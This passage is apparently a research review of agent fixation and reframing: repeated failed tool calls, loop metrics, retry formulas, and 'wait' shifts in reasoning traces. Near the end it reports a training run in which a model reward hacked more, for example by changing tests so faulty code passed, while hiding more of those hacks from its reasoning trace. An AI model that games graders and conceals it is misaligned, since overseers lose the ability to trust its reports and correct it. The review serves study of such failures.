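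Conversation may be more like the second case. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews the running-total result, also cites a 2025 finding by Laban and colleagues that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation.

### Copying a failed call

An agent's context normally keeps each failed action along with its error message. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether this makes the model less likely to write the same action again. The *corrective gain* compares the probability of the failed action before and after the failure goes into the context:

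corrective gain = log P(action | context before) − log P(action | context with the failure)

The gain is positive if the record of the failure makes a repeat less likely, as intended, and negative if it makes a repeat more likely. For example, if the probability of a repeat rises from 2% to 10%, the gain is ln 0.02 − ln 0.10, or about −1.6.

The record of a failure contains both the text of the action and an error message. To separate their effects, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral reply such as "Call recorded." The rise in log-probability with the neutral reply is the effect of copying, because the model has seen the action but not its result. Any further change with the original error message is the effect of its meaning. In the example, if the neutral reply alone raised the probability from 2% to 8%, copying would account for log(0.08/0.02), or 1.4, of the full 1.6, and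 meaning for the remaining log(0.10/0.08), or 0.2.

Gumaan tested six small models on tool calls in a simulated office. Seeing a failed call and its error message made all six more likely to repeat that call. Copying accounted for 83% of the effect, and the error message also made a repeat slightly more likely, possibly because it named the failed tool again. When the models had to choose between the failed call, the correct call and two other wrong calls, the average probability of the failed call rose from 0.06 to 0.54. Three models also repaired short Python programs. In that task the error message made them less likely to repeat the failed program, but the tendency to copy it was far stronger.

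Changing the wording of the error message had almost no effect, even when the message named the argument that the model should have used. Telling the model not to repeat failed calls did not make a repeat less likely either. Most of the harm came from the text of the failed call. Replacing that text with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the effect, and replacing it with just "attempt 1 failed" worked at least as well.

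These models had at most 1.7 billion parameters (weights), far fewer than the models people normally use as agents. The effect was smaller in larger models of the same family. A line through the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. However, leaving out one model at a time moves that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the estimate. Whether the effect exists in frontier models is unknown.

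Copying a string is also a narrower failure than fixation on an approach. In one run, an agent wrote the same faulty file-writing call five times. When Gumaan blocked exact repeats, the agent kept the call and added pieces of the error message as an extra argument. The count of exact repeats would improve, even though the agent was still taking the same approach.

### A model of retries in a shared context

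If failures make later attempts worse, retries within one context should succeed less often than the resampling baseline. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, turns this into a formula. The first attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and every attempt after a failure succeeds with a lower probability *q*, because the failure is in the context. The chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is then

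1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^(k − 1)

If *q* equals *p*, this becomes the ordinary formula for pass@k.

Yang applies the new formula to figures from Verdent AI, whose coding agent solved 76.1% of a set of software tasks with one attempt and 81.2% with up to three. If the attempts were independent, three would solve 98.6% of the tasks (1 − 0.239³), which is 17.4 percentage points more than the agent did. The formula matches the real figure if *q*, the chance that a retry succeeds after earlier failures, is 11.3%.

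The match is weak evidence for the explanation, because Yang chose *q* to fit the one number it was meant to explain. Differences between tasks could produce the same figures even if the context did no harm. Suppose the agent always solves 69% of the tasks, solves another 14% half the time, and never solves the remaining 17%. It would then solve 76% of the tasks with one attempt and 81% with three independent attempts.

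Yang's comparison shows that this is a serious possibility. The agent USEagent solved 33.2% of its tasks with one attempt and 49.5% with five, while the formula for independent attempts predicts 86.7% for five. Each attempt started afresh, so earlier failures can't have caused the shortfall, and Yang attributes it to differences in task difficulty. Verdent's attempts also may not have shared a context. Yang infers that they did from the company's description of them as consecutive attempts on the same issue.

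Yang also proves that clearing the context before each retry always raises the success rate. The proof assumes that failures do harm (*q* is lower than *p*), so it isn't evidence that they do. The predicted 21% increase in solved tasks for Verdent's agent is the increase from 81.2% to 98.6%, and most of it would disappear if the unsolved tasks were just harder.

### Is a restart like taking a break?

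Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, argues that any benefit from clearing a model's context must come from removing information, not from the passing of time. A new session contains nothing from the old one, whether a second or a year has passed, and the model does not rest or keep working on the problem in between. Song therefore considers it misleading to compare clearing the context to a person leaving a problem alone for a while.

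Song's experiment used Claude Opus 4.6 to look for 150 errors planted in 30 pieces of code, documents and scripts. The model reviewed its work under three conditions: once in the session that had produced it, a second time in that same session, and in a new session that received only the finished piece. Song scored each review with F1, which combines the share of reported errors that were real with the share of real errors that the model found. Review in a new session scored 28.6%, a single review in the original session 27.1%, and a second review in the original session 21.7%.

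When Song averaged three runs, the new session still had an advantage over the second review but not over the single review. Song had claimed an advantage over the single review in the first version of the paper, but narrowed the claim after finding that one run's records could not be verified. The reviews also differed in language, since the model wrote in English in new sessions and in Korean in old ones.

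The second review followed the first without a delay, so the experiment can't show whether time matters. This doesn't affect the argument, because waiting changes nothing for a model with the same weights and context.

Smith and Beda's students could still have remembered some of what they had tried before the break, and those memories may have helped them. A restarted model keeps nothing from its earlier attempts, so a series of restarts can only match the resampling baseline. If restarting helps, the old context was keeping the model's performance below that baseline, but this doesn't show that the model has reframed the problem.

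### When starting again helps

Yang recommends always clearing the context before a retry, but Gumaan found that this was the worst of the methods for reducing repetition. In Gumaan's test, a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model worked on 24 simple office tasks, with up to six steps per task. The table shows how often its failed actions exactly repeated an earlier failure, and how many tasks it solved.

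| After a failed call, the context contains | Exact repeats | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and the error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description of the failure, without the call | 16% | 33% |
| Nothing about the failed call | 80% | 33% |
| The call and the error message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |

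The rate of repeats after deletion was high because Gumaan ran the model at a temperature of zero. When deleting the failed call restored the context that had produced it, the model produced the same call again. Gumaan says this result applies only to such deterministic settings.

The two findings are compatible at a higher temperature. A restart removes any influence from the failed attempt, and random sampling can produce a different answer. But the model is still as likely to start with the wrong approach as it was the first time.

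Whether to restart then depends on whether the earlier failures have raised or lowered the model's chance of finding the productive frame. Suppose a fresh attempt finds it 5% of the time. If failures in the context have lowered that chance to 2%, restarting more than doubles it for the next attempt. If the model has used its failures to rule out bad approaches and the chance has risen to 15%, restarting cuts it back to 5%. Yang's theorem covers only the case where failures lower the chance.

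A tester could easily mistake a model that has run out of tokens for one that is stuck. *It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) reports results for two small models that started again from scratch with larger token budgets. On one group of problems, Ministral-3 solved none with 1,024 tokens and 79% with 8,192, so it had mostly been running out of tokens. Larger budgets didn't help Gemma-4, which solved 10% to 12% throughout.

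Continuing from earlier work can also be a better use of a token budget than restarting. The same study made nine comparisons between runs that continued from a long partial solution and runs that started again with the same number of tokens. Continuing did better in all nine, though these cases were selected because short restarts had fallen short. With the largest budgets tested, restarts matched the success rate of the partial solutions in nine of 13 cases, so much of the earlier work's benefit was a head start that restarts could make up with more tokens.

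## What does repetition in an agent's actions show?

Tests with planted drafts or tools that stop working take effort to set up. Recordings of ordinary agent runs are much easier to get, and repeated actions are the most visible sign in them that an agent may be stuck. A program can count repetitions without knowing whether the final answer was right. However, the counting rules differ, and some also count a lot of behavior that isn't fixation.

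### A run as a path through states

*TIDE* (2026) treats a run as a path through the states of the environment. In FrozenLake, where the agent crosses a grid to a target while avoiding holes, the state is the agent's position. A *cycle* is a stretch of the run that starts and ends in the same state and visits no state twice in between. An action that changes nothing is a cycle of one action. A *loop* is a cycle that exactly repeats the one just before it. The *Loop Ratio* is the fraction of all actions that are in loops.

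Suppose an agent starts in cell A, with cell B to its right, cell C below it and a wall below C. It reaches the target in ten actions:

| Actions | Moves | Path | Actions in loops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | Right, left | A → B → A | 0 |
| 3–4 | Right, left | A → B → A | 2 |
| 5 | Down | A → C | 0 |
| 6 | Down, into the wall | C → C | 0 |
| 7–8 | Down, into the wall, twice | C → C → C | 2 |
| 9–10 | Right, right | C → D → target | 0 |

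The first trip to B and back doesn't count, and neither does the first bump into the wall. The Loop Ratio is 4/10, or 40%.

The pseudocode printed in *TIDE* gives only 20% for this run. It also registers the overlapping cycle B → A → B, and then fails to match the second A → B → A with the first. As written, it counts only repeated actions that change nothing. If the program behind the published results works the same way, those results undercount longer loops.

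*TIDE* covers 17 models in five environments. The table shows ten of them on 100 FrozenLake puzzles.

| Model | Loop Ratio | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 63.3% | 6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct | 37.7% | 61% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 32.0% | 59% |
| Phi-4 | 24.3% | 66% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 9.8% | 91% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 5.4% | 12% |
| GLM-4-32B | 5.1% | 67% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 1.4% | 62% |
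| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.0% | 97% |

*TIDE* concludes that a low Loop Ratio is necessary for good performance but not sufficient. It was not sufficient for Llama-3.1-8B, which rarely looped but still failed 88% of the puzzles. "Necessary" seems too strong, because Phi-4 spent almost five times as large a share of its actions in loops as GLM-4-32B and solved about as many puzzles. The claim that larger models in a family loop less also fails here, because the larger Qwen3-Instruct model looped more than the smaller one.

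Another experiment in *TIDE* suggests that the ratio does not measure how much an agent's past holds it back. The experiment compares agents that see their whole history with agents that see only the task and the current state. The score is the share of puzzles solved so far, averaged over the steps of the run, so early solutions count for more. Seeing the history lowered Phi-4-reasoning's score on FrozenLake from 70.7 to 48.8, although this model hardly ever looped. It raised Qwen3-4B-Instruct's score slightly, from 42.8 to 46.1, although that model spent a third of its actions in loops.

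One reason may be that an agent can loop even when it ignores its history, because it faces the same state with the same probabilities each time and will often choose the same action again. Such an agent fails to use feedback, but its earlier attempts haven't made the wrong action more likely. *TIDE* also finds that models are unusually certain of their next action while looping, and attributes loops to overconfidence. The certainty could equally come from the tendency Gumaan measured to copy failed calls.

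### Identical calls and overlapping thoughts

Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used simpler rules in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, a report from a network of government AI institutes. Part of the report covers two unnamed open models working on cybersecurity puzzles, in which an agent has to find a hidden string of text. One rule flags a run if the agent makes the same tool call, with the same arguments, at least three times in a row. Another flags it if two consecutive reasoning steps have a Jaccard similarity above 75%. Jaccard similarity is the number of items two texts share, such as words, divided by the number that appear in either.

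| | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with three identical calls in a row | 28.9% | 12.4% |
| Runs with over 75% overlap in reasoning | 55.3% | 3.6% |
| Failed runs in which the agent gave up | Under 10% | About 40% |

Model E tended to solve more puzzles than Model F, even though it looks far more stuck. In one comparison, it solved 67.5% of the easier set and Model F solved 56.5%. Part of the explanation is probably that Model F often abandoned puzzles, as the last row shows, and a run that has ended can't contain any more repetition. Under these rules, a single occurrence is enough to flag a run, so an agent that keeps going is more likely to be flagged. The Loop Ratio is less affected because it divides by the length of the run.

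On the harder set, Model E persisted until it had used up its 2.5 million tokens in 81% of its failed runs, and doubling the limit barely raised its success rate. We would expect this from an agent that takes extra steps on a failing approach, but the puzzles may also have been too hard for Model E whatever it tried.

### When worse information goes with fewer loops

Zenkri and Brock (2026), in *Probing an Embodied LLM*, used a lockbox to study loops. The lockbox is a mechanical puzzle with four movable parts, and whether one part can move depends on the positions of the others. The agent doesn't know these dependencies and has 20 actions to free a target part.

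On a real robot, OpenAI's o1 solved the puzzle in 80% of trials whether it received camera images or an exact description of the parts. It took 15 actions to reach that rate with the exact description but only 11 with ordinary colour images, even though it misread the results of about a fifth of its actions from the images. There were only ten trials of each kind, so the difference could be due to chance.

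Zenkri and Brock then tested in simulation whether false observations could help the agent. GPT-4o received a written description of the parts, and the simulator reported the opposite of an action's actual result with a set probability. GPT-4o succeeded in 23.3% of trials when the reports were accurate. Success peaked at about 66% when 40% of the reports were false, and fell when more of them were false.

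Zenkri and Brock count a loop whenever a sequence of three or more actions appears at least twice in a trial, even if other actions come in between. About 80% of trials with accurate reports contained a loop, and the figure was about 26% lower at the noise level where success peaked. Loops and success were negatively correlated (−0.69). Zenkri and Brock favour the interpretation that false reports break up repetitive sequences, but don't claim to have proved it. An agent that tries to move a blocked part sees no change, so nothing new prompts it to act differently.

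Chance alone produces many such repeats, which weakens the loop count as evidence. With four parts to choose from, there are 64 possible three-action sequences. A run of 20 actions contains 120 pairs of non-overlapping sequences, so an agent that chose parts at random would average almost two matches. It would have at least one match in about three quarters of full-length runs, close to the 80% for GPT-4o. In a run that succeeded after ten actions, the chance of a match would be only about one in five. Some of the correlation therefore arises because success ends a trial early.

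The rise in success, which doesn't depend on how loops are counted, is also a reason for caution. When 40% of reports are false, each one is only slightly more informative than a coin toss, so the agent is very unlikely to have understood the mechanism better. The noise probably made its choices more varied, as a higher temperature might. A tester could check this by running an agent that picks parts at random, which would serve as the resampling baseline for this puzzle.

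### Leaving a loop with and without saying so

In *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) tested what a model does when it ought to change course. They stopped recorded runs just before a decision, gave the recorded context to a model and had another model score its next action. Every model therefore started from the same history, unlike in ordinary runs.

In one group of cases, the history already contained repeated actions that the agent should have recognised and replaced. Claude 3.5 Sonnet received the lowest score in 23% of these cases, GPT-4o in 35% and Llama 3.1 70B in 59%. These are older models. The scoring model matched human ratings only 76% of the time on a sample from the whole benchmark, and a single next action can't show whether an agent has left a loop for good.

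In a related group, the agent's last action had no effect. The agent gets two points if it mentions the failure in writing and responds sensibly, one if it responds sensibly without mentioning the failure, and none if it carries on as though the action had worked. A deliberate retry counts as a sensible response.

Two of the printed examples show why the distinction is useful. One agent notes that it failed to open a colleague's chat and clicks the link again, which earns two points. Another resends a request with the same reasoning, word for word, as if for the first time, and earns one point. A program that compared only actions would treat the two alike. But the scoring gives an agent that silently switches to a better approach less credit than one that announces the switch. A test of reframing should give the silent switch full credit, because the agent's actions provide the evidence.

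### Keeping to a plan after the world has changed

An agent can also persist with a plan that was right at first. *STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) has 227 tasks in which an event partway through can invalidate the agent's plan. For example, prices might change while an agent is buying the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39% of the tasks. Four models also attempted versions without these events and all did better on them, so the events caused some of the difficulty.

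Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that a common failure was to continue with the old plan, calling the same tools with similar arguments without checking what had changed. One agent kept retrying a route after something had blocked it. Agents also misread the cause of a failure. One mistook a legal restriction for a technical fault and tried to recover from it as if it were one. This agent responded to the failure but still represented the problem wrongly, and a rule that looks for identical calls could easily miss that error.

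Reducing repetition only slightly improved the success rate. Hui and colleagues trained one version of a small model on recordings of completed tasks, and another on the same recordings with blind retries removed and checks of the current state added. The second version averaged 15.3 tool calls, down from 32.7, but its success rate was only 25.1%, up from 23.1%.

### Two ways a loop count goes wrong

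An agent can stay in the wrong frame without repeating itself. For example, an agent might rewrite a function nineteen times when the fault is in a data file. If every edit is different, each produces a new version of the program, so the Loop Ratio is zero even though the agent never changes its frame.

An agent can vary its actions more and still perform worse. When Seah and colleagues raised Model E's temperature from 0.55 to 1.15, it made about 142% more distinct tool calls on the easier puzzles, while its average score fell by about 39%. They call the number of distinct calls "approach diversity", but an agent can issue any number of different commands while following the same approach.

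The opposite error is to treat a sensible retry as fixation. Suppose an agent tries to download a file, the server times out twice, and the third identical request works. A person would probably have done the same, but the rule of three identical calls flags the run, and the Loop Ratio counts the second request as a loop because neither of the first two changed anything.

Unreliable environments are common enough for this to matter. In one of the cybersecurity puzzles, an agent couldn't download a file that opened normally in a web browser, apparently because of a fault in its virtual machine. Seah and colleagues illustrate stagnant reasoning with an agent that writes twice in a row that it is giving up because the system doesn't respond. The agent had already decided to stop, and it repeated itself because it failed to end the run.

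A loop is therefore decent evidence of fixation only when repeating the action can't help and the agent has already received the result that shows this, as with the wall in FrozenLake. Even then, a tester has to compare the agent with fresh attempts from the same state. The absence of loops isn't evidence of reframing, because none of these rules records which frame an action belongs to.

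## Do announced changes of mind in reasoning traces mark real reframing?

A reasoning trace might show an agent's frame better than a count of repeated actions does, because models often write that they are changing their approach. The best-known example is DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the Chinese company DeepSeek trained by rewarding correct answers. In 2025 DeepSeek reported an "aha moment" in which the model broke off a solution, wrote "Wait" and began to re-evaluate it step by step. Some researchers took such passages as a sign that models can correct themselves without outside help.

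*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces to find out whether announced changes of mind lead to better answers.

### How the study found changes of mind

The models worked on 500 problems from the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, 130 cryptic crossword clues and 500 Rush Hour puzzles, in which the player slides vehicles around a crowded grid to free one of them. The crossword clues are the closest to insight problems. A solver who looks for a word hidden in the letters of "Shoe liner at home on fish" won't find the answer. The solver has to read the clue in parts, where "at home" gives IN and "fish" gives SOLE, which makes INSOLE.

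d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on all three tasks, and Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1-8B on only the mathematics. They trained each model with a reinforcement learning method that DeepSeek had also used, and saved a copy, or *checkpoint*, every 50 steps. At each checkpoint, the model answered every problem eight times at each of four temperatures.

A program searched each trace for phrases such as "wait", "scratch that" or "I was wrong". If it found one, GPT-4o judged whether the model had then made a material change to its plan, such as rejecting a candidate answer or switching methods. A trace counted as having a *shift* only if it passed both steps. GPT-4o's labels matched the majority of human annotators on 18 of 20 sampled traces. Pairs of annotators agreed only about 70% of the time, so even people find these changes hard to identify.

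A change can also count as a shift without reframing the problem. Under the annotators' instructions, switching from completing the square to factoring is a shift, but both are standard ways to solve the same quadratic equation.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro reserve the term "aha moment" for a stricter case. A problem and a checkpoint qualify if they meet three conditions:

- All earlier checkpoints almost always failed the problem.
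- Traces from earlier checkpoints almost never contained a shift on that problem.
- At this checkpoint, traces with a shift are correct more often than traces overall.

Only 1.79% of the samples met all three conditions. However, the failures in the first condition come from earlier versions of the model and are not in the current version's context. The definition therefore identifies a change that came from training, whereas an agent reframes a problem in response to failures during the task.

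Eight answers per problem are also too few to show that a shift helped. In the printed mathematics examples, only one of the eight traces for each problem contained a shift, and that trace was also the only correct one. If shifts had nothing to do with success, the shift would still fall on the correct trace one time in eight. In one of these examples, the model's printed answer is −1/27 and the right answer is 27, so the grader seems to have accepted a wrong answer.

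### Why traces with a shift are more often wrong

Shifts appeared in 6.31% of all traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B answered correctly in 2.57% of its traces with a shift and 16.44% of those without one. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro conclude that shifts are symptoms of unstable behavior, not a way for models to correct themselves. The table gives the results by task, including those for two larger models that they tested but did not train.

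| Model | Task | Traces with a shift | Correct without a shift | Correct with a shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Crosswords | 1.2% | 9.6% | 20.1% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Mathematics | 2.6% | 32.7% | 14.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Rush Hour | 14.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Mathematics | 1.5% | 66.1% | 28.2% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | Mathematics | 5.0% | 45.7% | 28.2% |
| GPT-4o | Mathematics | 2.5% | 65.8% | 33.8% |
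| DeepSeek-R1 | Mathematics | 5.0% | 54.3% | 20.4% |

The overall comparison for Qwen2.5-1.5B is misleading because it combines the three tasks. About 83% of the model's shifts occurred in Rush Hour, where it almost never found a solution with or without a shift. Even if traces with a shift were right as often as the others on the same task, their combined success rate would be only about 5%, compared with 16% for the rest. Roughly four fifths of the gap in overall success rates therefore comes from the mix of tasks.

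Differences between problems within a task can mislead in the same way. Suppose a model solves an easy problem 90% of the time and a hard one 10% of the time, whether or not its trace contains a shift. Suppose also that shifts occur in 1% of its traces on the easy problem and 9% on the hard one. With 100 traces for each problem, the ten traces with a shift are right 18% of the time on average and the other 190 are right 52% of the time, because most of the shifts occur on the hard problem.

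d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro correct for this with *problem fixed effects*. Their statistical model includes a separate term for the difficulty of each problem, so it estimates the effect of a shift by comparing traces on the same problem. In the example, it would correctly find no effect. In their mathematics data, the correction reduced the gap from 18 percentage points to 8 for Qwen2.5-1.5B, from 38 to 8 for Qwen2.5-7B, and from 18 to 5 for Llama. Much of the original difference came from hard problems, but traces with a shift were still less accurate.

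The correction can't account for differences between traces on the same problem. A trace that has already gone wrong is more likely to run into a contradiction, which gives the model a reason to write "wait". In one printed trace, the model has to find two numbers, *a* and *b*, where *a* is smaller than *b*, their greatest common divisor is 210 and their least common multiple is 210³. The model left out the factor 7 when it factored 210, made another mistake with the exponents, and concluded that both numbers were 210. Because this contradicted the condition that *a* is smaller than *b*, it began to consider other combinations. It finally answered that *a* has infinitely many possible values, when it has eight. GPT-4o classified this as a shift, although the model had made the errors before it changed course.

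An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Out of 100 traces on one problem, 80 start well and contain no shift, and 72 of them reach the right answer. The other 20 contain an early mistake. In ten of these the model changes its approach, and three reach the right answer. In the other ten it carries on, and one does. Changing approach after an early mistake therefore triples the chance of success. But only 30% of all traces with a shift are right, compared with 81% of the other 90, so the shifts look harmful. Problem fixed effects wouldn't help, because all the traces are on the same problem.

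The data therefore show that, at least in mathematics, a shift is a poor sign that an answer is right. But the models might have done no better without shifting. To test that, a researcher would have to stop traces just before the shift and compare continuations that change approach with those that don't.

### Crosswords, larger models and silent changes

Crosswords were the exception. With the temperature at zero, Qwen2.5-1.5B was right in 37% of traces with a shift, about 28 points more than in the others. The advantage shrank at higher temperatures and became a disadvantage of about five points at 0.7. Shifts may have helped on crosswords because a clue gives the number of letters, so the model can tell that some candidates are wrong. The result at temperature zero is weak evidence that shifts help, because it rests on about 200 traces with a shift. Across all temperatures, the estimated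 benefit after correcting for difficulty was three points, which could easily be due to chance.

The crossword prompt also told the model to write "Wait, we need to reconsider" whenever a candidate failed a check, and included a worked example of this. The model may therefore have announced some changes of mind only because it was following instructions.

The evidence on larger models is harder to interpret. In their main text, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro report that DeepSeek-R1's shift rate in mathematics is between 0% and 0.25%, depending on temperature, and call the resulting estimates unstable. But their summary table gives 4.96%, and a more detailed table lists 997 shifts in 20,000 traces. Their figures for GPT-4o are also inconsistent. If the lower rates are right, DeepSeek-R1's shifts are too rare to tell whether they help.

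The conditions also didn't suit DeepSeek-R1. The mathematics prompt set a limit of 750 tokens, far fewer than the model normally writes, which left little room to start again after a failed approach. Its accuracy was about 54%, far below its usual score on this benchmark. GPT-4o judged only the first 4,096 characters of each trace, so it would have missed any later change.

D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro acknowledge that unannounced changes are another gap. Annotators checked 100 of Qwen2.5-1.5B's mathematics traces that contained none of the listed phrases and found no shifts. But with a sample of 100, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, slightly more than the rate of announced shifts in that task, so silent changes could be as common as announced ones.

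### A second look on request

Researchers can also choose when a model should reconsider, which avoids the problem that errors cause shifts. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro had the models answer each problem, then queried them again with the added prompt "Wait, we need to reconsider. Let's think this through step by step." Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy rose from 32.2% to 40.6% on MATH-500, but by less than half a point on crosswords and hardly at all on Rush Hour.

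A second random attempt can't explain the gain in mathematics, because only the second answer counted and a fresh attempt would have been right about 32.2% of the time, the same as the first. Random retries would change as many answers from right to wrong as from wrong to right, but 50,574 changed from wrong to right and only 23,500 from right to wrong.

This is good evidence that the second query helped the model, but not that the model reframed the problems. The second query came with another 750 tokens, so the model may have completed solutions it had no room to finish the first time. It may also have corrected arithmetic mistakes without changing its method. A second query with a neutral sentence, such as "Please give your answer again", would show whether the request to reconsider made the difference. The effect also depends on the model. Qwen2.5-7B gained 6 points on the mathematics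 problems it repeated, but Llama lost 4.

d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro suggest asking for a second look only when a model is uncertain. They measure uncertainty by the *entropy* of the next-token probabilities, averaged over the answer:

H = −Σ p_i log p_i

where p_i is the probability of token *i*. If two tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 0.69. If one has a probability of 99% and the other 1%, it is about 0.06. Among the fifth of mathematics answers with the highest entropy, accuracy rose from 20% to 35%, compared with a rise from 36% to 42% for the rest.

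The less certain answers were more often wrong at first, so they had more room to improve. An analysis that controlled for the problem and for whether the first answer was correct found no reliable link between entropy and success on the second try. A separate test on the final checkpoint, with three other wordings of the request, found a strong link. It is therefore unclear how useful entropy is for choosing when to ask for a second try.

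### Right answers that a model writes down and drops

A model can also find the right answer while reasoning and then submit another, as some did on the puzzles in *TuringSpace*. *The Metacognitive Bottleneck* (Mizumoto, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports the same behavior on NazoNazo, a set of 201 Japanese children's riddles based on puns, numbers and the parts of written characters. A well-known riddle of this type asks which *pan* (bread) you can't eat. The answer is a frying pan (*furaipan*). To solve it, you have to stop thinking about bread and treat *pan* as a sound.

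Mizumoto and colleagues tested 38 models from 2023 to 2025, allowing one attempt per riddle and no web searches. On 120 of the riddles, models that reason at length averaged 17.6% and other models 7.6%. A comparison group of 126 people, who each answered 20 of these riddles online, averaged 52.9%. GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored within the margin of error of the human average, so the models' average scores are weak evidence of how the models of late 2026 would perform.

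The human average is also a rough guide, because scores clustered at 0 and 20 out of 20. Some people may not have tried, and others may have known the riddles from childhood or looked up the answers.

Mizumoto and colleagues call it a *verification failure* when a model's final answer is wrong but an accepted answer appears word for word earlier in the trace. They counted these cases in the four models with usable traces.

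| Model | Riddles answered | Correct | Verification failures | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 194 | 72 | 48 | 39% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 199 | 42 | 48 | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 201 | 61 | 35 | 25% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 201 | 29 | 9 | 5% |

If Grok 4 had submitted the right answer each time it appeared in the trace, its score would have risen from 37% to 62%. Gemini's would have risen only from 14% to 19%, so most of Gemini's errors had another cause.

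Verification failure differs from failure to reframe. A model that never considers a meaning of *pan* other than bread is still in the wrong frame. A model that notices the pun, writes "frying pan" and then rejects that answer has found the productive frame but doesn't stay with it. These failures call for different remedies, because a hint about the pun would help the first model but give the second no new information.

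The count can't fully separate the two, because a right word can appear in a trace for the wrong reason. A model looking for inedible kinds of bread might list stale bread, plastic bread and a frying pan, then reject the frying pan because it isn't bread. The program would count this as a verification failure, although the model never recognized the pun. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to check whether the trace explains why the answer fits.

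Mizumoto and colleagues call their figures a lower bound because the program misses correct answers that are worded differently. But the program can also overcount, because a short Japanese word can turn up by accident in a long trace, especially since Japanese puts no spaces between words. Searching each trace for the answers to other riddles would show how often such matches occur by chance.

The traces also contain the opposite error, in which a model settles confidently on a new but incorrect reading of the riddle. Mizumoto and colleagues compare this to false insight in people. The model has changed its frame, so a test that scores only right answers would miss the reframing.

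To limit contamination, Mizumoto and colleagues propose rotating three sets of riddles. The open set, which currently has 42 riddles, is public. The blind set, which has 159, stays private, and the researchers publish only a *hash* of each riddle, a code that lets others confirm later that it hasn't changed. The third set would contain riddles written after a model's training data ends and would stay private until the test is over. If a model did much better on the open set than on equally hard new riddles, it would probably have seen the open ones.

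The current blind set only partly protects against memorization, because all 201 riddles come from a public website where the answers are one click away. Like Alavi Naeini and colleagues, Mizumoto and colleagues cite the models' low scores as evidence against memorization, but this leaves open whether GPT-5 memorized answers. Mizumoto's team is preparing a new blind set from children's books that aren't available online.

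### Changes that a trace leaves out

Both studies rely on a trace to record what the model considered. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) warned that traces can fail to do this. Training can make the problem worse, and Google provided an example in October 2026 when it released safety information about its Gemini 4 Argon model. Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) introduced the company's approach, and Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gave the details.

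*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage about *reward hacking* from the report. In reward hacking, a model earns its training reward through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. For example, a coding model might change a test so that a faulty program passes. Google analyzed a small training run that put pressure on the model's reasoning trace as well as its answers.

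During the run, signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks grew in proportion to the signs in the solutions, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number left unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

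In a comparable run without that pressure, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the start, which supports Google's view that the pressure on the trace caused the change. The run was small and wasn't part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere.

A model that reward hacks changes its goal from doing the task to satisfying the grader, which is a change of frame. A program that looks for "wait" or "let's try another way" would miss cases where the model doesn't announce this change. If training rewarded a model for sounding reflective, it could also teach the model to announce changes it doesn't make, and the program would wrongly count those. A tester therefore needs to know whether training rewarded or penalized what a model wrote in its traces, which outsiders usually can't find out.

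People who think aloud also leave things out. In Nasvytis and Fan's matchstick experiment, much of the benefit of experience hardly showed in what people said. But experimenters don't normally reward people for hiding their thinking.

### What remains after a model drops an interpretation

Even an honest announcement may overstate the change. *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses* (Ding, 2026) studied this with sentences that mislead the reader at first, such as "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods." Most people first think that the man hunted the deer. When they reach "ran", they have to reread "the deer" as the subject of a new clause.

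Ding tested whether the abandoned reading still affected what models wrote next. After such a sentence, Ding gave a model a fragment such as "While the nurse washed" and compared how likely it was to continue with "the baby" as the thing washed with how likely it was to add a comma and start a new clause. Ding also used comparison sentences with an added comma, a verb like "slept", or both, to separate the effect of the wrong reading from the effects of punctuation and verb choice.

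The sentence made the first kind of continuation more likely in all 22 models in this comparison, roughly doubling the odds on average. The effect was about three quarters as large as that of a sentence in which the man really does hunt the deer. Ding calls this influence a *residue*.

To find the source of the residue, Ding used *activation patching*, which replaces some of a model's internal values with values from another run and measures what changes. A language model computes internal values for each token when it processes that token, and doesn't revise them when later words show that the first reading was wrong. Ding replaced the values for "the deer" with those from a version of the sentence with a comma after "hunted", where the deer is never the object. This removed almost two thirds of the residue on average, and nearly all of it in the two largest models. Replacing the values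 for "ran into the woods" removed almost none. The models had therefore kept the old reading in their context and were still using it.

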